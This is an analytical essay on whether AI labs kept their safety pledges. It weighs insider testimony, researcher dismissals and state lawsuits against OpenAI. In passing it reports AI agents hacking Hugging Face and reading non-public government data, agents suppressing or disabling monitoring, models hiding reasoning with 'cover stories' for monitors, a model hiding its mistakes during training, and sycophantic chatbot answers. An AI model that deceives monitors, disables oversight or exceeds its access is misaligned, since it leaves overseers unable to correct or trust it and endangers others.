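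A lab can make a reasonable argument for a condition of this kind. Suppose it is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months before finishing a dangerous model. If the rival carries on, it finishes a similar model two months after the first lab would have. The pause has delayed the arrival of such a model by only two months, and the cautious lab is now four months behind. If the lab had been a year ahead, the same pause would have delayed it by the full six months. A lab that cares only about the world's safety might therefore pause only when it has a long lead.

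The example assumes that the rival ignores the pause. But a public pledge might make it easier for other labs to stop, or for governments to insist that they do, and each lab that drops its pledge gives the others another reason to drop theirs. A promise to pause only with a long lead will also rarely require a lab to do anything, because the leading labs are usually close together, and each lab will judge for itself whether its lead is long enough.

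Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, goes further and says the companies are now "planning to release" systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That overstates what the institute found, because a clause that allows a lab to continue isn't a plan to release something unsafe. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few months after he said it. But the labs had once promised to give up the option to continue, and they have kept it.

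Besides setting their own policies, all four labs promised at the Seoul summit not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* mentions no exception for competition. Anthropic can revise its own framework, but it made the Seoul commitment to the British and South Korean governments as well as to the public. It could point to the clause that lets signatories change their approach, but it would have to argue that the clause covers the central promise as well as the methods for keeping it. That reading would leave the promise with very little force.

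### Does it matter that the change was public?

These cases differ in how openly the labs changed course.

| Promise | What happened | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | The team reportedly received far less | Probably broken, with no public withdrawal |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High-risk models | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them and said they weren't required | Disputed |
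| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | It paused training, then resumed and released Astra | Apparently kept, on its own judgement |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | It removed the pledge from its policy | Openly rewritten |
| xAI: thresholds and a way to stay below them | It published a framework that critics say has no link to release decisions | Partly kept |

A lab is more honest when it openly rewrites a safety promise than when it quietly breaks one. When Anthropic published its new policy, critics could compare it with the old one and debate the changes, and customers who disliked it could go elsewhere. OpenAI's superalignment researchers had no such warning. They may have turned down other jobs because they expected to have a fifth of the company's computing power, and they could not know they wouldn't get it until they had spent months asking for chips.

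SB 53 also treats weakening a safety framework differently from violating it. A lab could comply in full if it published a weaker framework before releasing a riskier model, but it could be fined if it released the same model first and updated the framework afterward, even though the public would face the same risk in both cases.

How much a changed promise hurts someone who relied on it depends on what they can still do about it. A business that pays for Claude by the month loses almost nothing when Anthropic changes its policy, because it can cancel. An engineer who joined a lab because it refused military work is worse off, because they can resign but can't take back the work they have already done. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

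Governments had more at stake than either. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and officials who trusted them had less reason to regulate quickly. Suppose a politician decided in 2024 that a law was unnecessary because the labs had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. If a lab withdraws that promise in 2026, the politician has lost two years. If the lab is honest about withdrawing it, the politician can at least start work on a law now, but the models are much more capable than they were in 2024.

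Rewriting a pledge to pause does more harm than rewriting most promises, because the pledge was meant to protect the public when a lab would be most tempted to carry on. If a lab weakens or drops the pledge as that moment approaches, the public loses the protection it was counting on, even if the lab is open about the change. Notice is therefore more useful if it comes well before the lab has a model that would trigger the pledge. OpenAI explained its reading of the High-risk safeguards in the report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, so anyone who had relied on the stricter reading learned of the looser one when the model was already on sale.

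## What have insiders said, and how far can they be believed?

Employees know things outsiders can only guess at, such as which warnings a lab ignored and what its chief executive told the board. They also own shares, join rivals and hold grudges, so their accounts need as much checking as a lab's own claims. Most of the public testimony is about OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company put several of its founders, executives and former directors under oath.

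### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a director, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had asked him for supporting evidence.

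Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission and asked the court to remove him. Musk also owns a competitor, so his lawyers had a strong motive to focus on Altman's honesty. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the memo. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, testifying by video, said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern that involved Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also testified about the decision. Altman disputed the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

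Altman's answer is weak evidence because he had his job to protect and nobody can check a general statement about his own character. Sutskever's testimony is more credible because it went against his own interests. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Sutskever now runs a rival AI company, but he still stood to lose a lot if Musk won.

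His reversal in 2023 weakens his account less than it might seem. He signed a letter calling for Altman's return, as did more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees. He told the court that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, which doesn't mean he had decided that Altman had been honest.

### How much did Sutskever see for himself?

The memo's main weakness is that much of it was second-hand. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyer went through it with Sutskever in a pre-trial deposition. Parts of the deposition appear in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy posted on an online forum. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had also repeated a claim that Murati had heard from another executive about why Altman left an earlier job, without checking it with that executive. He had not spoken to several other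 people he named in the memo either, and said that doing so "didn't occur to" him.

One part of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the safety board that reviewed OpenAI's launches. When the lawyer asked whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that board, Sutskever didn't know. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view.

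He did have some direct experience. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have been lying to one of them, but a manager who dislikes confrontation or changes his mind can give the same impression.

Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He may therefore have been quicker to notice evidence for removing Altman than evidence against it.

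The reliance on Murati matters because several accounts of Altman's behaviour can sound like independent confirmation even if they share a source. Suppose each account is three times as likely to exist if Altman habitually misled colleagues as if he didn't. Three independent accounts would multiply the odds that he did by 27 (3 × 3 × 3). If all three people were repeating what Murati had told them, the odds would rise only about threefold.

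Toner testified that the board's discussions began when Sutskever confided in her, so her account depends partly on his. But she had herself asked for the safety panel's records before GPT-4's release. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The article reported that the directors had already found Altman "had not been forthcoming" on a range of issues. Murati, the original source, also testified at the trial, so both sides could question her.

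OpenAI's lawyer also suggested that Toner had ties to Anthropic. A month before Altman's dismissal, she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever and Altman had discussed whether she should leave the board. The weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the idea.

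Toner may therefore have had both a grievance and some sympathy for a competitor. But the merger talks came after Altman's dismissal, so they are weak evidence of why it happened. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger and had at one point favoured removing Toner, so his agreement with her about Altman is more convincing than a friend's would be.

After Altman's return, two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal, and it interviewed Sutskever. The inquiry could have settled some of this, but it produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker*'s reporting. The public therefore has good evidence that people who worked closely with Altman came to distrust him, but much weaker evidence that he told any particular lie. Proof that he lied to the board would show that the directors could not do their job of supervising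 him, but not that OpenAI had misled its customers.

### Why people leave, and what they say

Commentators often treat departures from a lab's safety teams as one long protest. The leavers' own reasons vary more than that.

| Who left | Lab | When | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | More freedom to publish and influence policy |
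| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Late 2024 | Her team had closed, and she could do more elsewhere |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what mattered most |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | The danger that AI could wipe out humanity |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | October 2026 | Too little care for the power of the models |

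Leike's complaint is among the most direct. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He led the superalignment team, so he knew how OpenAI had treated the team's requests for computing power, and the anonymous accounts of the missing 20% of computing power fit what he said. He soon took a similar job at Anthropic, a competitor, which gives him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but a safety researcher unhappy at one lab would naturally look for work at another.

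Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, left OpenAI in the months after Leike resigned. Their exits show that OpenAI was losing experienced people, but they don't show that each of them had seen something wrong. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

When Brundage left OpenAI, he criticised the whole field's lack of readiness but did not accuse the company of hiding it, though his departure could easily sound like an accusation. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and said the company had offered to support his future work.

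The two resignations of February 2026 provide even less evidence of broken safety rules. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Sharma planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, so he doesn't seem to have been seeking attention or a better job. But "pressures" is too vague to check. Hitzig was more specific. She fears that advertising money will weaken OpenAI's promises to label advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them from influencing its answers. This is a prediction, and readers can judge it from public information as well as she can.

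Coxon left Anthropic days after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". His warning drew enormous attention, but the event that alarmed him happened at a competitor, and he learned of it from a public report. His resignation therefore adds little to the case that Anthropic misled anyone, though it is good evidence of how frightened some researchers are.

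### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, so he was better placed than most to judge its safety work. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told NPR that releasing products and fixing them later "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots", but isn't careful enough for agents that act in the world (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He was therefore accusing OpenAI of carelessness in failing to adapt, which is different from saying that the reports he oversaw were false.

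OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which gives this claim some support. But in July it had restarted its hacking tests before it understood how its agents were escaping, which fits Robinson's description much better than OpenAI's.

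Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* says Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Hiring the firm shows that he wanted a large audience, but has no bearing on whether he was right. The best support for his account comes from Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI and called the core of the criticism correct. Achiam had no grievance and had a reason to defend the company.

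### Paying to keep the right to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement. This left him free to criticise the company, though he still had to keep its secrets.

Kokotajlo had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. His sacrifice is hard to explain unless he believed what he was saying, though it doesn't prove he was right. It also suggests others may have had similar doubts and kept quiet. If 40 of every 100 people who left a lab had a serious complaint, and nine in ten of those signed such an agreement, the public would hear from four of them and might conclude that the other 96 were content.

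The few insiders who speak out tend to be those with the strongest feelings or those best able to bear the consequences. Their views may therefore not be typical of their colleagues', but their small number alone is not a good reason to dismiss them.

### Three dismissals and two explanations

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued for keeping models' written reasoning visible, so that people can monitor what a model is doing. Balesni had drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Korbak had told colleagues he worried that METR would get too little access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

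On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

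The two sides disagree on almost every important point.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" | They had spoken up about safety, and the official reason was a pretext |
| Did they leak secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
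| Was it wrong to use Signal, a private messaging app? | OpenAI hadn't approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Did they know what they had done wrong? | The investigation confirmed breaches of policy | Nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled |

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, OpenAI must object to something Wang did with the information, but it hasn't said what.

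Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. The deleted messages might have settled the question, and without them neither side can easily prove its case. People do use disappearing messages for innocent reasons. Sutskever, for example, sent his memo to the directors by disappearing email because he was afraid someone would leak it.

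OpenAI has a plausible reason to be strict, because a rival could profit from knowing how its models work. Anthropic also excludes the design of its models from what its staff may share with METR. But the three had been pressing OpenAI on a subject that was embarrassing the company, and it dismissed them within weeks of the article about Astra. That timing fits either explanation, since a leak would also have led to an investigation.

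Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI seldom enforces against people it finds less troublesome. Security staff questioned other employees too, so it would help to know whether any of them had done similar things and kept their jobs. OpenAI could show an independent reviewer the evidence without publishing secrets.

Before he was fired, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. Thezvi, who quotes the post, reports that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, mainly because of OpenAI's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, had said the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. That history is a fair reason for suspicion, but none of those outsiders had seen the evidence.

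In a letter to the board, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion of safety. A research leader replied in a memo to staff that the company "strongly agreed". Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. If he is right, the dismissals have made it harder for the public to learn about future problems, whatever reason OpenAI had for dismissing the three.

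### What more than two dozen anonymous sources told Axios

The insiders' broadest claim is also one of the hardest to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

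Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. This disagreement makes it less likely that a single faction had agreed on a story beforehand. But two dozen people may all have heard about the same few tests, just as several of the claims about Altman originated with Murati. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many were employees or how many saw the models misbehave firsthand.

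Public documents support part of the account. In September OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes during training, which confirms deceptive behaviour in its models. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote the same month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Neither document shows that the newest models are impossible to control, which is a much stronger claim.

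Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The fear concerns future decisions, so test logs can't confirm it. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Both answers describe real trade-offs, but neither statement, as Mills quotes it, disputes what the sources said about the models.

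### What the silent majority thinks

The two dozen people who spoke to Axios are a tiny fraction of the workforce at frontier labs. Before her dismissal, Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow down AI development. She guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. Axios's sources would be less than 0.2% of that.

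The petition is therefore a better guide to how widespread the worry is, though it probably undercounts the people who share it, because some who agreed won't have wanted to sign. But the signatories were asking for a slower AI race. An employee can want that while believing their own lab has been careful and honest, so the 1,386 signatures can't be counted as reports that labs cut corners or misled the public.

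Treating insiders who haven't criticised their lab as evidence in its favour would be just as wrong. People who stay may agree with their employer, or they may need the salary, own shares, or hope to do more good from the inside. Even public support can be misleading. At least one employee who signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return told Obsolete that they had changed their mind once more information came out.

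Responding to the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK. If the employees testified to Congress, questioners could ask each of them which model they tested, what they saw it do, and whom they told, all of which the anonymous accounts leave out.

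## What have courts and regulators alleged, and what has been proved?

Courts can compel companies to hand over documents and witnesses to testify under oath, so a lawsuit could settle many questions that anonymous insiders leave open. By late November 2026, though, no state suit against OpenAI had produced a ruling on whether the company deceived anyone. The year's biggest penalty and biggest settlement were both in cases against Meta over Facebook and Instagram rather than its AI models.

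### Florida's ten counts

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in the state court for Highlands County. Four of the ten counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraud and public nuisance.

The Florida Attorney General objects to several kinds of claim about ChatGPT.

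| Claim | Evidence that Florida sets against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and restrictive dieting |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI allegedly tested GPT-4o for only a week so that it could launch before a Google model |
| ChatGPT can handle complex work, such as helping to run a 2,000-acre farm | Chatbots often misreport the news, and lawyers have cited court cases that ChatGPT invented |
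| ChatGPT has human characteristics, which Florida says it implies by using "I" and emotional language | It is software that imitates how people talk |

Judges fined a California lawyer $10,000 and a New York lawyer $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The rulings are good evidence that ChatGPT can produce convincing falsehoods in serious work, but they went against the lawyers, who have a duty to check what they file.

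Florida could also win on unfairness even if its deception claim fails, because unfairness doesn't require a false statement. Under one version of the unfairness test, the state would have to show that a product causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

Florida wants civil penalties, damages (including punitive damages), and a permanent ban on collecting data from children under 13 without notice and parental consent. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for minors into its products. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* quotes the company as saying these include a tool that predicts users' ages and gives them a more protective version when their age is uncertain. Florida says the free version doesn't verify anyone's age. Both statements can be true, because predicting an age isn't verifying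 it. A court would need to know how often the tool mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult.

The two sides spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July because one count relies on a federal law that protects children's privacy online. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), and accused OpenAI of stalling. In its brief, OpenAI cited three similar cases that federal judges had sent back to state courts, but only to argue that it shouldn't have to pay Florida's legal fees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September, Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reported that the federal judge had sent this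 case back too. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

Altman has also reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him personally. If he wins that argument, he could leave the case without anyone deciding whether he misled the public.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and misrepresenting its safety. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI's leaders had asked governments to restrain them. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

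A ban on misleading claims would follow naturally from Florida's suit, but the state's request to halt development of new OpenAI models goes much further, because no customer in Florida has been misled by an unreleased model. To justify the halt, the state would have to rely on its negligence or nuisance claims. The request was still pending when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a late-October account of the state's campaign in Hindustan Times, mentions no ruling.

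### Eight states sue on one day

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Such laws generally let a court order a company to change its conduct and fine it for each violation.

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. Much of the alleged deception is in how the chatbot talks rather than in advertising. Most adults who read "I'm so sorry you're going through this" know that software wrote it, but a lonely 13-year-old may not, which matters if ChatGPT is intended partly for teenagers.

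Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. This allegation is easier to check, because chat logs would show whether that happens and how often.

OpenAI replied that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. But the states' case is mostly about the heaviest teenage users, and the average doesn't show how much time they spend. If 99 out of 100 teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

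### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models and has little to do with what ChatGPT tells teenagers. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

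According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. He contrasts that assurance with the warnings OpenAI missed before the attack and a June incident in which its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

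That last fact is the most damaging, because oversight isn't constant if the agents can switch it off. California's harder task may be to show that customers cared. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails may not care how OpenAI isolates its hacking tests, but a business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems would have good reason to.

California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI reported about 80 incidents to the state, and if a court counted each one as a violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. The other remedies matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged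 misconduct.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out and says it will keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has ruled on either claim.

### One safety promise under the legal test

Deception is hard to prove. For example, OpenAI posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To prove this was deceptive, Florida must show that the claim was likely to mislead a consumer who acted reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.

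"Helps keep" means some protection, not complete safety, so a single bad conversation wouldn't make the post misleading. "By default" is more definite, and a parent would take it to mean that the protections work without anyone changing the settings. Florida points out that the parental controls do little until a family links its accounts, but OpenAI can answer that the default protection is the teenage version of ChatGPT. The best evidence would be a test of ordinary teenage accounts, with the settings untouched, done while the post was online. The 2025 test, in which researchers posed as teenagers, was too early to settle this.

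If new tests produced similar results, the rest of the case would be fairly easy to prove. OpenAI aimed its claim at parents, who can't see most of their children's conversations and have no practical way to check whether it is true. The FTC presumes that safety claims matter to buyers. The claim could have led parents to buy a subscription they otherwise wouldn't have bought, or led to harm to a child they would otherwise have kept off ChatGPT.

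OpenAI could reply that the post was only puffery. That defence would probably work for the statement that safety is core to its mission. It might also work for "built with safety in mind", because nobody can measure what a company had in mind. Florida reproduced that phrase from OpenAI's website on the first page of its complaint, with a footnote reading "Not so". "Safe by default" is harder to dismiss as puffery because it describes how the product works.

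Another defence is that OpenAI disclosed the risks. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida quotes this warning to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, but the same passage helps OpenAI argue that it hid nothing. Few parents read technical reports, though, so a warning there is unlikely to correct a reassuring post. OpenAI also admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". After that, it would struggle to claim that it didn't know ChatGPT might flatter a vulnerable user.

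OpenAI could also ask which parents saw the post and acted on it. This wouldn't defeat the deception count, because the state needs to show only that the claim was likely to mislead, but it's a serious problem for the separate fraud count, in which Florida claims that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances. LinkedIn is mainly a professional networking site, and Florida may struggle to find parents who chose a chatbot for their children because of a post there. Florida also alleges in the fraud count that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but fraud normally requires actual knowledge.

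OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out is the weakest answer to a charge of deception. A lab that promises parents safety is responsible for that promise even if every lab's chatbot sometimes gives teenagers dangerous advice. The complaint is more useful against a charge of negligence, because competitors' practices are some evidence of what counts as reasonable care, though a whole industry can be careless. It may also persuade a judge that one company shouldn't have to follow rules its rivals can ignore.

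### Why public nuisance is harder to prove

A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. Polluting a town's river is a typical example. Florida's complaint defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". In California, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

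The state has to prove more for a public nuisance claim than for deception. A misleading advertisement can break the law even if nobody gets hurt, but for nuisance the state must show harm or a threat to the public at large. Many separate injuries to individual users don't necessarily meet that requirement.

Florida must also show that ChatGPT caused the harm. It cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much time to spend with it, and the heaviest users may have done so because they were already lonely. For the violent crimes in its complaint, Florida must also address the fact that another person decided to commit them.

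California doesn't have that problem, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. But the best-documented damage fell on one private company, so Bonta relies on the other incidents and on the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users to argue that the harm is public. A court would then have to weigh that risk against the public's need for testing to find out whether models are dangerous. California responds that it objects only to unsafe testing.

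States bring nuisance claims anyway because a court that finds a nuisance can order the company to fund a remedy for the whole community. In August 2026, New Mexico won a $567 million order of this kind against Meta.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had given him explicit instructions, as 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports. Florida quotes passages of their complaint alleging that the chatbot also discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him.

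Ten days later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, wrote to the company's board about the danger to children. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) quotes Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as accepting that perfection is "impossible" but calling Raine's death "avoidable". He also thought the company should verify its users' ages.

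Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers said OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. By the time Florida sued, WNYC counted more than 20 private suits over harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT.

These suits mostly treat ChatGPT as a defective product. The title page of Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a typical example, lists claims for faulty design, failure to warn, negligence and "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a duty to protect someone and then carrying it out carelessly. Under that last theory, a lab's public promises about safety could help create the duty. But each family has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and suicide usually has several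 causes.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another complaint, in which an anonymous woman says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She reported him to OpenAI, which allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no action against his account. Her claim is easier to test than most, because OpenAI's records should show when it received the warning and what it did next.

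OpenAI has set out its legal defences most fully in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack. In October OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's arguments that a chatbot isn't liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If the court accepts the second argument, product-defect claims would fail, but negligence claims might survive.

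OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech. A victim's widow replied that this right doesn't protect it in the suit, Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Free speech is a more plausible defence for what a chatbot tells its users than for what a company tells its customers, since the US constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising.

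The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November 2026). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would allow a claim based on them. A ruling for either side therefore won't establish what part ChatGPT played in the shooting.

Florida prosecutors are running a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role, as the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* confirms. OpenAI says ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". In Canada, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI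 over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

### Investigations of the whole industry

OpenAI faces most of these suits, but regulators have also looked at its rivals. In August 2025, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including all five frontier labs, after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. The attorneys general warned the companies that they have legal duties to children, but didn't find that any of them had broken the law. The California Attorney General's Office lists the recipients in *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

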